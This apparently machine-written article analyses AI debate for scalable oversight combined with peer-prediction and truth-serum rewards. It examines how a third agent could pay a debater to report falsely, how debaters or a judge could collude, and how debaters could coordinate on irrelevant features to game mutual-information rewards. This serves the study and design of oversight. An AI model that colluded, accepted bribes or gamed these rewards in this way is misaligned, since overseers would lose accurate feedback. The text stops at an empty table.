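# Rewarding two AI debaters for the truth when a third agent can pay one of them

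## Two debaters, a truth-serum reward and a third agent who can pay

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check unaided. Two systems argue before a judge, usually a human, and the verdict determines the reward each receives in training. If honest arguments tend to win, training should push both systems towards honesty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate training feedback to systems whose work is beyond humans' ability to judge.

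In economics, a truth serum is a payment rule for information that nobody can verify. The rule scores each report by how well it fits what others report and predict, so the payer doesn't need to know the correct answer. The name comes from Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), in which respondents also predict one another's answers and earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies a BTS approach to language models' habit of telling users what they want to hear, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related score both to evaluate models and to train them.

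A designer could combine the two ideas by letting two debaters, A and B, argue and using a truth serum to set their rewards. This would avoid depending on a judge who may not recognise the truth. But a truth serum works by reducing the reporter's reward for a false report, and someone else may be willing to make up the loss. The question is whether the reward still draws out the truth when a third agent, C, gains from a false report and can pay A to make it.

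### The debate game and its zero-sum rule

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game in five steps. Both agents see a question. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one. They take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The last step is a zero-sum reward, where one agent's win is the other's loss and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

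Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, because each agent has a reason to point out any serious problem with the other's answer. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. In their own small experiment, a classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two agents chose the pixels to support rival labels, it picked the honest side 88.9% of the time. The researchers assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie, so the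 experiment gives no evidence about agents that might prefer to cooperate.

(The word "debate" has a second use in machine learning, for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, and only debate before a judge matters here.)

The zero-sum rule discourages collusion between the debaters because their rewards always add up to 1. If A wins with probability *p*, B wins with probability 1 − *p*, so any agreement that gives A more gives B exactly that much less. A could compensate B only by handing back the whole gain. According to Irving and colleagues, even agents that remember earlier debates can do no better than treat each one as a separate game, since a favour in one debate takes as much reward from one side as it gives the other.

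They also considered rewarding both agents when both act honestly, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the agents could settle on statements that sound consistent but are all lies. Alice's interest in exposing Bob is the protection against this. They also worry that a strong agent might hack the debate environment so that both agents win forever, in which case the game would no longer be zero-sum, whatever its rules.

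Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a formal model in which each debater's payoff lies between −1 and 1 and is always the negative of the other's. They warn that without this zero-sum condition, the debaters gain incentives to collaborate in ways that reduce accuracy, as in "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Their two examples are rewarding both agents when both answers seem good and penalizing both when the debate ends inconclusively. A designer who merely dislikes wasted debates could add the penalty without noticing that the game is no longer zero-sum. The warning is a paragraph in their discussion of obstacles, without a theorem or an estimate of how much accuracy a debate would lose. The claim about incentives hardly needs more support, but whether trained agents would find such an arrangement is a separate question. *Scaling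 Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists among the limits of its own debate experiments that advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge.

Later designs differ on whether to keep the two-player zero-sum game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) deliberately drops it and has both debaters share the aim of reducing the judge's uncertainty and point out weaknesses on either side. In the theory behind that design, a debater's payoff is the information its message adds about the right answer, given everything said so far. This payoff would remove the temptation to lie together, but a designer who doesn't know the right answer cannot calculate it directly.

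The zero-sum rule fixes the sum of A's and B's rewards, but that sum doesn't include C's gain. Suppose winning is worth 1 to A, and a verdict for B is worth 10 to C. If C pays A 2 to argue badly on purpose, A and C both come out ahead, and B gets an undeserved win. So even though the original debate game gives the debaters no reason to collude with each other, a third party can still bribe either of them.

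### Paying for information that nobody can check

In a truth serum, each agent has a private signal, which is what it alone has learned about the question, such as the result of its own attempt to verify a proof. The agents also share a common prior, meaning that before anyone receives a signal, they agree on how likely each answer is and how likely each signal is under each answer. After receiving its signal, an agent updates this prior by Bayes' rule to form beliefs about the answer and about what signals the others have probably received. The designer can use the agent's belief about the others' signals.

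Proper scoring rules are the tool for paying for beliefs. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) gives the usual strict version, in which an expert maximizes its expected payment only by reporting its true belief. The best-known example is the Brier rule, which in one simple form pays 1 − (*x* − *q*)², where *q* is the announced probability of an event and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. An agent that believes the probability is *p* but announces *q* loses (*p* − *q*)² in expectation, so any misstatement lowers its expected payment, and a large one lowers it much more than a small one. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) points out that a rule remains proper if all payments are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added. A designer can therefore make lying as expensive as the budget allows.

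A scoring rule needs an event that everyone eventually observes. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, replaces that event with another agent's report. Suppose agent A reports its signal. The designer uses the common prior to work out what a holder of that signal would expect another agent, B, to report. The designer treats this expectation as A's forecast and scores it against B's actual report, called the reference report. If B is truthful, A does best by being truthful too, because a false report would give it a forecast it does not believe. Truth-telling by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own report while the others keep to theirs.

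The result depends on two conditions. First, A's signal must be statistically related to the report that scores it, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) stresses. Otherwise A's signal would not change its forecast of B's report, and A would have no reason to report one signal rather than the other. Second, the agents must have a common prior, an assumption that *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* calls unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. That paper proves that a large and diverse pool of agents can make up for differing priors, but this helps little in a debate, where the pool is two agents and perhaps a third.

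### The claim-checking example

The numbers and arithmetic in the worked case come from *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014), a paper on online reviews that uses the example of a customer rating a plumber. Here the agents check a claim instead.

A claim is sound with probability 0.8. Each agent checks it privately. The check comes out "sound" with probability 0.9 if the claim is sound and 0.15 if it is not, and the agents' errors are independent given whether the claim is sound. So before checking, an agent expects to see "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

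After seeing "sound", the agent puts the probability that the claim is sound at 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96. Another agent's check will then come out "sound" with probability 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.87. After seeing "unsound", the agent's belief in the claim falls to 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32, and the probability that another agent saw "sound" falls to 0.39. An agent with an "unsound" signal therefore still thinks it more likely than not (0.61) that the other check also came out "unsound". The designer's reward can rely only on the gap between 0.87 and 0.39.

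The designer pays A only when A's report matches B's. Let *x* be the payment for two matching "sound" reports and *y* the payment for two matching "unsound" reports. For truth to beat falsehood by exactly 1 after either signal, the payments must satisfy

0.87*x* − 0.13*y* = 1 and 0.61*y* − 0.39*x* = 1.

The solution, rounded to the cent, is *x* = 1.54 and *y* = 2.62. The rarer match has to pay more because otherwise an agent that saw "unsound" would have an incentive to go along with the likely majority.

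| A's signal | A's report | Chance that a truthful B matches | Payment on a match | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sound" | "sound" (true) | 0.87 | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| "sound" | "unsound" (false) | 0.13 | 2.62 | 0.34 |
| "unsound" | "unsound" (true) | 0.61 | 2.62 | 1.60 |
| "unsound" | "sound" (false) | 0.39 | 1.54 | 0.60 |

In both cases a false report costs A about 1. This is the truth margin: the expected reward an agent loses by reporting falsely when the others are truthful. Jurca and Faltings treat the margin as something the designer chooses, large enough to offset whatever the agent might gain from outside by lying, and they measure all other payments in units of it. (The Brier rule would do the same job. With forecasts of 0.87 and 0.39 its margin is 0.48², or 0.23, and multiplying the payments by a little over four brings that to 1.)

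Unlike the debate reward, this payment rule does not have a constant sum. Before any money from C, A and B together collect 5.24 when both report "unsound", 3.08 when both report "sound", and nothing when they disagree. A designer who replaces the verdict with this rule no longer has to rely on the judge, but gives the debaters a common interest in agreeing, which is the situation Kovařík and Carey warned about.

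### Where C stands and what it can promise

C can be an outsider, an agent that submits no report but gains if the answer comes out a certain way. For example, C could be the system that wrote the claim under review. An outsider can influence A only by paying it.

C can also be a respondent, a third checker whose own report enters the reward formula. If the designer uses C's report as the reference for A, C has a second way to reward A for a false report, which is to choose its own report so that A's matches. In the claim-checking example, this is worth up to 2.62 to A, and the designer pays it.

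C can also be the judge. In ordinary debate, a corrupt judge can reward A through the verdict. Under pure peer prediction, the verdict doesn't affect anyone's reward, so a judge who wants a false report must offer A something else. Judges in training may well be AI systems, because human time is expensive. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a simulated human judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, "perhaps in collusion with the system we are training", and they leave open whether tests of the judge's capabilities could rule this out for sufficiently capable models. Kovařík and Carey consider bribes from a debater to the judge, but their formal model cannot represent this because it treats the judge as part of the rules, not as a player.

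The timing of the offer also matters. Before the check, A can choose among four plans: report honestly, always report the opposite of what it sees, always report "sound", or always report "unsound". If C makes the offer early, it pays A to adopt one of these plans, and A accepts without knowing whether the plan will require a lie on this claim. If C makes the offer late, A has already seen its signal and knows whether the report C wants is false. Agents that talk late can also share their signals, and Jurca and Faltings prove that once A knows the reference reports, no payment scheme can make truth strictly better than lying for both of A's possible signals.

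C can pay for the report or for the outcome. Suppose the claim passes only if both A and B report "sound", and A has seen "unsound". A payment of 1 for reporting "sound" is worth 1 to A, but a payment of 1 for the claim passing is worth only 0.39, because B will probably report "unsound". But C can often observe the verdict and not A's report, so the less efficient payment may be the only one available.

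A and C may also have no way to enforce their deal. If C pays first, A can keep the payment and report truthfully. If A reports first, C can refuse to pay. If they deal only once and both foresee this, they won't reach an agreement. Human conspirators have the same problem, but AI agents may have better ways around it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that an AI may be able to make its commitments more credible by showing another AI part of its code or its chain of thought. The agenda raises this as a direction for research and reports no case of it. Kovařík and Carey also observe that a debater trying to bribe or coerce a judge doesn't need to be able to carry out its promises and threats, as long as the judge believes it can. The same presumably holds if A believes C's promise.

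### What one AI agent can pay another

A side payment is a transfer between agents that the designer of the reward neither makes nor controls. (Economists sometimes use the phrase differently, for the designer's own incentive payments.) Jurca and Faltings take "payment" broadly, to include preferential access to resources, social status and bonus points. For AI agents, a transfer counts as a payment to A if it raises whatever A maximises, and its value to A depends on the rate at which it does so.

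Money passes this test only in some set-ups. An agent that manages a budget or has instructions to earn can value a transfer from C. A model trained only on its peer-prediction score gains nothing from money, unless it has learned to value money in some other way. Points inside an environment, such as tokens, computing time or tool calls, work if the environment lets agents transfer them. Jurca and Faltings give Yahoo and Slashdot as examples of sites where users could not transfer their points or karma.

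C can offer A favours in return, such as matching A's reports on the next ten claims or going easy on A in a later debate. This works only if the two meet again and something (memory, or a habit that training has fixed in both) leads C to keep its side of the deal. Irving and colleagues' argument that repetition does not matter covers two agents whose rewards sum to a constant in every round. It does not cover cases where C joins in or the reward is peer prediction.

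The hardest kind of payment to detect is a shared training reward, because nothing changes hands. Jurca and Faltings describe the web version, in which one person controls several accounts and cares only about their total earnings, so side payments between the accounts "do not have to physically occur". An AI developer can create the same situation by accident. If A's training signal is its own reward plus some fraction λ of C's, then a gain of *V* to C acts on A as a payment of λ*V*, with no offer, promise or message for a monitor to intercept. Sharing weights does not by itself have this effect. Irving and colleagues propose running both debaters on the same weights, and each copy's moves can still earn credit only from its own side's result. The effect depends on how the training procedure assigns credit, which is worth checking before looking for deliberate schemes.

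Side payments are impossible when only the designer sets A's reward, A's reward does not depend on C's, the environment contains nothing to transfer, and no memory or repeated contact links one claim to the next. C can still make promises, but an A that acts on empty promises during training loses about 1 each time and receives nothing, so the habit would probably fade. If a model already tends to believe such offers and nobody trains it further, nothing corrects that tendency.

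### Truthful schemes and informative reports

A scheme is truthful if reporting one's own signal is an equilibrium. Reports are informative if a reader can still learn something from them about the right answer. Reports can be informative even when the scheme isn't truthful, and vice versa.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the claim-checking payments, but so is reporting "unsound" on every claim. A and B would then collect 2.62 each time, instead of the average of about 1.40 for honesty, and tell the reader nothing. Neither would gain by deviating alone, because a debater whose report doesn't match the other's is paid nothing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets a much stricter standard, under which every equilibrium must lead to correct answers on almost all questions. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016)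 takes a middle position, allowing untruthful equilibria but ensuring that they pay less than the truthful one.

Suppose that C persuades A to reverse every report, so that each one is false. A reader who knows about the reversal and hears "unsound" concludes that A saw "sound" and puts the claim at 0.96, just as it would after an honest report of "sound", so no information is lost. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) treats an untruthful strategy as a way of processing one's data, which can never add information, and makes an exception for mere relabelling in its guarantee that truthful reporting earns a strictly higher reward. A reader who does not know about the reversal hears "sound" and puts the claim at 0.96, when it should put it at 0.32.

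If C instead pays A to always report "sound", A's report carries no information and the reader's belief stays at the prior of 0.8. Most bribes would probably have a smaller effect. Suppose A reports "sound" one time in five when it sees "unsound", and the reader knows this rate. A report of "sound" then raises the reader's belief to 0.92, rather than the 0.96 it would reach if A were honest. A report of "unsound" still lowers it to 0.32.

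## Choosing a reward formula for two debaters

The claim-checking payments have two drawbacks in a debate. The designer has to know the prior to calculate the amounts 1.54 and 2.62, and A and B have a common interest in agreeing. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) seems to remove both drawbacks, but it needs more respondents than a debate has. Its designer doesn't need to know the prior, and with the right weight the scores sum to zero, as they do in ordinary debate.

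### Prelec's score

In BTS, each respondent gives an answer and also forecasts the share of respondents who will give each possible answer. The designer then calculates two figures for every answer *k*: its actual share, *s*ₖ, and the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, *g*ₖ. A respondent who answers *k*, and whose own forecasts are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, scores

ln(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ).

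The first term, the information score, is positive when the answer is more common than the respondents forecast. The second term is the forecast score, and the designer chooses its weight, α. The forecast score is a proper scoring rule with a maximum of zero, which a respondent reaches by forecasting the actual shares exactly.

Each agent expects its honest answer to be "more common than forecast" because it has one piece of evidence for that answer that the others, on average, lack, and so it expects them to underestimate it. In the claim-checking example, an agent that has seen "unsound" expects 61% of the others to have seen the same. It knows that anyone who saw "sound" will put that figure at only 13%, so it expects the average forecast to be about 42%. For "sound", it expects a share of 39% against an average forecast of 58%. An agent that saw "sound" expects a share of 87% for its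 own signal, against an average forecast of 81%. This holds even for an agent that believes it is in the minority, which would have a reason to lie if the designer simply paid for agreement.

With a very large number of honest respondents, an agent that saw "sound" expects an information score of 0.07 for saying so and −0.38 for saying "unsound". An agent that saw "unsound" expects 0.25 for saying so and −0.70 for saying "sound". The truth margins, meaning the expected gains from telling the truth instead of lying, are roughly 0.4 and 0.9.

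The zero-sum property follows from adding up the scores of all *n* respondents. A fraction *s*ₖ of them gave answer *k*, so their information scores total *n* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ). By the definition of a geometric mean, the logarithms of their forecasts average ln *g*ₖ, so their forecast scores total *n* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*g*ₖ / *s*ₖ). This is the first total with its sign reversed, so the two cancel at α = 1. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes that they cancel for every set of reports, honest or not. The respondents as a group therefore gain nothing from an agreement, though some may be able to gain at the expense of the rest.

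### How many respondents BTS needs

Prelec's proof that honesty is an equilibrium applies to an unlimited number of respondents. He also gave a finite version for three or more, which *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) sets out in detail. The designer compares each respondent with every other, and for each pair calculates the shares and the mean forecast from the reports of the remaining *n* − 2. The designer also adds an imaginary vote for each answer so that no share is zero. With only two respondents, nobody is left to supply the mean forecast, so the formula is undefined.

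With three respondents the formula is defined, but an agent can still score higher by lying. Suppose three agents check the claim, two are honest, and the other has seen "sound". Its expected information score is −0.50 if it says "sound" and 1.66 if it says "unsound". This happens because the imaginary votes give "unsound" at least a third of the vote, far more than the 13% that an honest "sound" respondent forecasts. Witkowski and Parkes prove with a similar example that the finite version fails at *n* = 3, and note that the number of respondents it needs depends on the prior, which the designer isn't supposed to know. The claim-checking example needs thirteen. With twelve respondents and honest forecasts, an agent that saw "sound" still does very slightly better by lying.

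The finite version isn't exactly zero-sum either. If three agents all answer "sound" and all forecast an even split, each scores about 0.46. The logarithms also cause a practical problem, because a respondent who forecasts 0% or 100% can receive an unboundedly negative score.

A designer of AI systems can easily get more respondents by sampling one model repeatedly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* treats a group of responses from one model to the same question as the population and scores each response against the group. This provides enough respondents, but the group can reveal only what the model tends to believe. If the model usually makes the same mistake, nearly all of fifty honest samples will contain it. Fifty samples of debater A also wouldn't be independent reports when a third agent can pay A, because a payment that changes how A behaves in training changes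 all of them.

### Why two respondents are not enough

The simpler group formula, which doesn't leave anybody out, can be calculated for two respondents. At α = 1 most of the terms cancel, and A's score becomes

½ ln(A's forecast for the answer B gave / B's forecast for the answer A gave).

A's own answer appears only in the denominator, so A earns the most by giving whichever answer B considers less likely. When B is honest in the claim-checking example, that answer is always "unsound", so an A that saw "sound" gains 0.80 by lying.

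Either debater can also guarantee itself an expected score of at least zero, without looking at the claim, by forecasting an even split and tossing a coin for its answer. This works whatever the other debater does, because the geometric mean of the other debater's forecasts for the two answers can't be more than one half.

Every zero-sum formula with two respondents has this problem. The argument below applies John von Neumann's minimax theorem and is not a result from the truth-serum literature.

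Suppose each debater sends a message, which may contain an answer, forecasts and arguments. A formula turns the two messages into a reward for A, and B receives a fixed total minus that reward. The designer may have used the prior to write the formula, but its only inputs are the messages. Suppose also that there are finitely many possible messages, as there are when messages have a maximum length.

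By the minimax theorem, this game has a value, *v*. A can choose its message, possibly at random, so that its expected reward is at least *v* whatever B sends. B can likewise choose its message so that A's expected reward is at most *v* whatever A sends. These safe strategies don't depend on the private signals, because the reward formula doesn't contain them.

Now suppose that honest reporting by both debaters is an equilibrium. After any signal, A must expect at least *v* from honesty, or it would switch to its safe strategy. On average it can't expect more than *v*, or B would switch to its own safe strategy. So A earns exactly *v* by being honest after every signal, and it would earn exactly *v* by playing safe. Every message that A might send when playing safe must also earn *v* after every signal, since a message that earned less would pull the average below *v*. So at least one message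 always earns A as much as the truth does. Honesty can be an equilibrium, but it can't be strictly better than ignoring the evidence, and the truth margin is zero for that message. If C wants A to send that message, any payment, however small, makes A prefer sending it to being honest.

For one-word reports the result is stronger. Because the signals in the claim-checking example tend to agree, each debater will report honestly only if matching reports pay that debater more, on balance, than reports that differ. But if matching reports pay A more, a zero-sum rule makes them pay B less. The only zero-sum rule that leaves both debaters willing to be honest therefore pays A the same amount whatever they both report.

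### What a judge or hard evidence adds

The argument has two exits, and ordinary debate uses both of them.

One solution is to use a judge with some knowledge of its own. The reward then depends on something besides the debaters' messages that can be correlated with their signals. Suppose the judge in the claim-checking example carries out an independent check. The designer translates "sound" into a forecast of 0.87 and "unsound" into 0.39, scores both forecasts against the judge's result with the Brier rule, and pays each debater its own score minus the other's, so the payments sum to zero. If A says "sound", B says "unsound" and the judge's check comes out "sound", A receives 0.36 and B loses 0.36. Neither debater can affect the part of its reward that comes from the other's report, so each keeps the full Brier margin of 0.23 for honesty. The judge doesn't have to know the right answer.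 Its check can be as unreliable as the debaters' checks, provided that the judge is honest and its errors are independent of theirs.

The other way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to use evidence that a debater can show only if it exists. The safe strategies in the proof require every message to be available after every signal, but a debater can point to a faulty line in a disputed proof only if it has found one. A judge who can verify that line, even if not the whole disputed proof, can reward the message, and an agent that ignored its signal couldn't reliably produce it. The agents in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment had this kind of evidence, since they chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change the pixels' values. Often only one side has such evidence, however, because a debater can show an error but usually can't show that there are none.

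If neither option is available, the designer has to give up the zero-sum rule between A and B. One way is to add a third respondent, who can provide an honest point of comparison, much as the judge's check does. Another is to let A and B's total reward vary, which doesn't require a third respondent. The remaining schemes do one or both of these.

### Robust BTS for three or more

Witkowski and Parkes designed robust BTS to work with three respondents and a designer who doesn't know the prior. As in BTS, each respondent reports an answer and a forecast, but there are only two possible answers. To score A, the designer uses a second agent's forecast as a starting point and a third agent's answer as the event to predict.

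Let *y* be the second agent's forecast of the share of "sound" answers. The designer raises *y* if A reports "sound" and lowers it if A reports "unsound". In both cases the change is the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The designer then treats the shifted forecast as A's and scores it against the third agent's answer with a quadratic rule, which pays 2*q* − *q*² for a forecast of *q* if the answer is "sound" and 1 − *q*² if it is "unsound". The designer scores A's own forecast in the same way and pays A the sum of the two scores.

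In the claim-checking example, an honest second agent forecasts either 0.87 or 0.39. The last two columns of the table give the probability A would assign to the third agent seeing "sound" if A knew both its own signal and the second agent's.

| Second agent's forecast | Shifted forecast if A reports "sound" | Shifted forecast if A reports "unsound" | A's belief if it saw "sound" | A's belief if it saw "unsound" |
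|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

In every case the honest report produces the shifted forecast closer to A's belief. A "sound" signal would always move the second agent's forecast up, and an "unsound" signal would always move it down. Since the two shifted forecasts are equally far from the starting point, the one on the same side as A's belief is nearer to it. Under a quadratic rule the expected loss depends only on the distance between the forecast and the belief, so the nearer forecast has the lower expected loss. This isn't generally true of other scoring rules.

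The shifted forecasts only roughly approximate A's belief, so the truth margins are small. An agent that saw "sound" expects an information score of 0.88 for the truth and 0.81 for a lie. An agent that saw "unsound" expects 0.80 and 0.58. To raise the smaller margin to 1, the designer would have to multiply the information scores by a little over 13, and an honest agent would then receive about 11.5 per claim before any payment for its forecast. The original claim-checking payments achieve a margin of 1 for an average of 1.40; the designer would have to pay more here because it doesn't know the prior.

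Robust BTS also has a dishonest equilibrium that scores higher than honesty. If all three agents always answer "sound" and forecast 100%, each receives the maximum score of 2, compared with an average of 1.72 for honesty.

Forecasts add complications, but without them the designer needs either the prior or many questions from which to estimate it. Witkowski and Parkes cite a result by Jurca and Faltings that, for a single question, honesty can't be made an equilibrium if agents report only their answers and the designer doesn't know the prior.

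### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, give three respondents different roles. The target and the source each report a signal. The expert forecasts the target's report, then revises the forecast after seeing the source's report. For each of the two forecasts, the expert earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target's actual report. Logarithmic scoring is proper, so the expert does best by forecasting honestly both times.

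The two versions of the scheme differ in whom they reward for the improvement. In the source version, the source receives the score of the revised forecast minus three times the score of the initial one. The source can't influence the initial forecast, so it can only try to make the revised forecast as accurate as possible by telling the truth. In the target version, the target receives the score of the revised forecast minus the score of the initial one. A random draw decides which agent is source and which is target, so both have a reason to be honest.

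The target version is less intuitive. Suppose the expert in the claim-checking example has seen "sound" and at first gives "unsound" a probability of 0.13. The source then reports "unsound", and the expert raises that probability to 0.30. If the target also reports "unsound", it earns ln(0.30 / 0.13), or 0.82. If it reports "sound", it loses 0.21, because the expert has become less confident of that answer. The target has to choose its report before it knows what the others have seen. Averaged over what they might have seen, the target earns 0.17 more by being honest than by lying after a "sound" signal, and 0.40 more after an "unsound" one.

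Honesty is best because the source's report raises the probability of the target's report by the same factor as the target's report would raise the probability of the source's. The designer is therefore paying the target as if its report were a forecast of what the source will say, and a lie amounts to a forecast that the target doesn't believe. This equivalence is special to the logarithm. Schoenebeck and Yu give a counterexample with three possible signals in which the Brier rule pays the target 0.0878 for honesty and 0.0990 for reporting the first signal as the second.

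They also show that BTS is a limiting case of the target version. If the source is a very large crowd, the revised forecast approaches the actual share of each answer, and the target's payment becomes the information score. With three respondents, though, the scheme loses BTS's zero-sum property. The designer's expected payout is proportional to the information that the source and target share beyond what the expert already knew. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty makes this payout larger than any other set of strategies does, apart from relabelling, in which agents swap the names of the answers. No scheme that works without the prior can penalise relabelling.

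In a debate, A and B could be the source and target, and a third system could be the expert. The designer would have to get the expert's initial forecast before it heard any arguments. If the set of answers is finite, the designer can avoid this sequence by asking the expert what it would forecast if the source gave a particular, randomly chosen answer, and paying for that forecast only if the source gives that answer.

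Two debaters can also do without the third system if the designer questions each of them twice. Schoenebeck and Yu describe later work by Prelec in which one agent's forecasts, made before and after it receives its own signal, replace the expert's. In the claim-checking example, B would forecast 0.75 before its check and either 0.87 or 0.39 after it. If A is paid for the improvement in B's forecast of A's report, A's truth margin is 0.50 after "sound" and 0.63 after "unsound". Both margins are larger than in the three-agent version, because the expert there already knows part of what the source knows from its own signal. It is often impossible to get a forecast from people before they have formed an opinion. This should be easier with an AI debater, since the designer decides when it sees the claim, although a model may already have formed a view of the subject in training.

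### Scoring two debaters over many questions

The remaining approach is to ask A and B many similar questions, collect only their answers and look for a statistical relation between them. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each agent for the mutual information between its reports and another agent's. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one set of reports by seeing the other. It is zero if the reports are independent, and 1 bit if both reveal the result of the same fair coin toss.

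The incentive comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. An agent that changes its reports at random, or by a rule that depends only on its own signal, can't increase their mutual information with another agent's reports. Lying therefore can't raise A's payment. In Kong and Schoenebeck's model this is true whatever strategy B uses, which is a much stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. They prove it for a very large number of questions, so that the designer can estimate the relation between the reports accurately.

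Yuqing Kong later replaced mutual information with a determinant, which needs far fewer questions. When questions have two possible answers, the designer divides them into two batches and makes a two-by-two table for each, counting how often each combination of answers occurred. The table's determinant is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. Each debater receives the product of the two determinants. Two questions per batch are enough in principle, although the payments are then very noisy. This minimum rises with the number of possible answers.

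With two claims per batch, honest debaters in the claim-checking example earn an average of 0.032. If A always reports "sound", one row of each table is empty, so both determinants are zero and A and B earn nothing. If A reports "sound" one time in five when it has seen "unsound", the average payment falls by 36%. If A reverses every report, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same, so relabelling doesn't change the payment under this scheme either.

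All of these results assume that the questions are statistically alike and that each agent uses the same strategy on every one. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that extra knowledge can easily break this assumption. For example, a reviewer who likes a paper but knows that its topic is unpopular may conclude that a scheme calibrated on all topics will mispredict the reviewer's rating. A bribe for one claim also violates the assumption, because A would then be honest about every claim except the one that matters to C.

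A more serious weakness is that the schemes reward any information the reports share, even if it is unrelated to the question. In the claim-checking example, two honest reports share about 0.15 bits. If A and B both report the result of the same coin toss instead, they avoid the work of checking and their reports share a full bit. Their reward would then be more than six times the reward for honest reports under mutual information, and nearly eight times under Kong's determinant.

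This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that each agent's report depends only on its own signal and private randomness, but it shows that the result can fail without that assumption. A and B don't need to communicate, because in place of a coin they can use any irrelevant feature of the claim that both can see, such as whether it contains an even number of words. Two debaters with the same weights and training might well settle on the same feature. Once B is using it, A earns nothing by being honest, so the habit sustains itself.

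### The formulas compared

The "respondents" column below gives the number of agents whose reports the formula uses. The last column lists the most obvious beneficiaries of collusion within each scheme. The amount A and a third agent can gain together depends on the third agent's role and needs a separate calculation.

| Formula | Respondents needed | Must the designer know the prior? | Zero-sum? | Who could gain by colluding |
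|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction with fixed payments | 2 | Yes | No | A and B, by always giving the rarer answer |
| BTS at α = 1 | Many (13 in the example, with the finite version) | No | Yes in the group formula, not exactly in the finite version | Some respondents, at the expense of the others |
| Difference of scores against a judge's own check | 2 and the judge | Yes | Yes, between A and B | Either debater with the judge |
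| Robust BTS | 3 | No | No | All three, by always giving the same answer |
| Source, target and expert | 3 | No | No | Source and target, by copying a shared coin toss; the expert with either of them |
| Prelec's forecasts before and after the signal | 2 | No | No | A and B |
| Mutual information or determinant over many questions | 2 | No | No | A and B, by copying a shared coin toss |

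## What an outsider must pay for a false report

Suppose C is an outsider who wants the answer "unsound". C can make offers only to A, and A trusts C to pay. B is honest. The designer uses the claim-checking payments, which are 1.54 when both reports are "sound" and 2.62 when both are "unsound".

If A has seen "unsound", C gets the report it wants without paying. If A has seen "sound", it accepts any offer above its truth margin of 1, so that margin is the price of a false report. If A thought C would pay only half the time, C would have to offer twice as much. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the price by ten. A larger margin is therefore the obvious defence, but the designer has to fund it on every claim, while C pays only on the claims it cares about.

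Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, design a peer-prediction scheme for agents that verify computations on a blockchain. An honest strategy must earn a positive expected reward, any other must not, and the designer chooses the margin between them. The researchers find that a scheme resists malicious or colluding verifiers best when the margin is wide and the payments are small. The size of the payments also determines what C must promise when A can't be sure that B is honest.

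### What C can observe

If C can see A's signal, C pays just over 1 when A has seen "sound" and says "unsound", and nothing otherwise. A sees "sound" on 75% of claims, so the expected cost is 0.75 per claim. If C can't see the signal, it can get the same price by making its offer before the check. Always saying "unsound" costs A 0.75 on average, so A should agree to do it for slightly more. But this works only if A keeps its word after seeing "sound", when it would gain 1 by breaking it.

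If C sees only A's report, it has to pay for every report of "unsound", including those A would have given anyway, and the cost rises to 1.00.

C can lower its expected cost to 0.86 by making the payment depend on B's report too. B, who reports honestly, says "sound" 87% of the time when A has seen "sound", but only 39% of the time when A has seen "unsound". So C can offer 1.15, payable only if A says "unsound" and B says "sound". If A saw "sound" and lies, it expects to collect 0.87 × 1.15, or 1.00, which covers its loss. If A saw "unsound" and says so, it collects only 39% of the time, so C spends less on honest answers.

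| C's offer to A, with B honest | What C must observe | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
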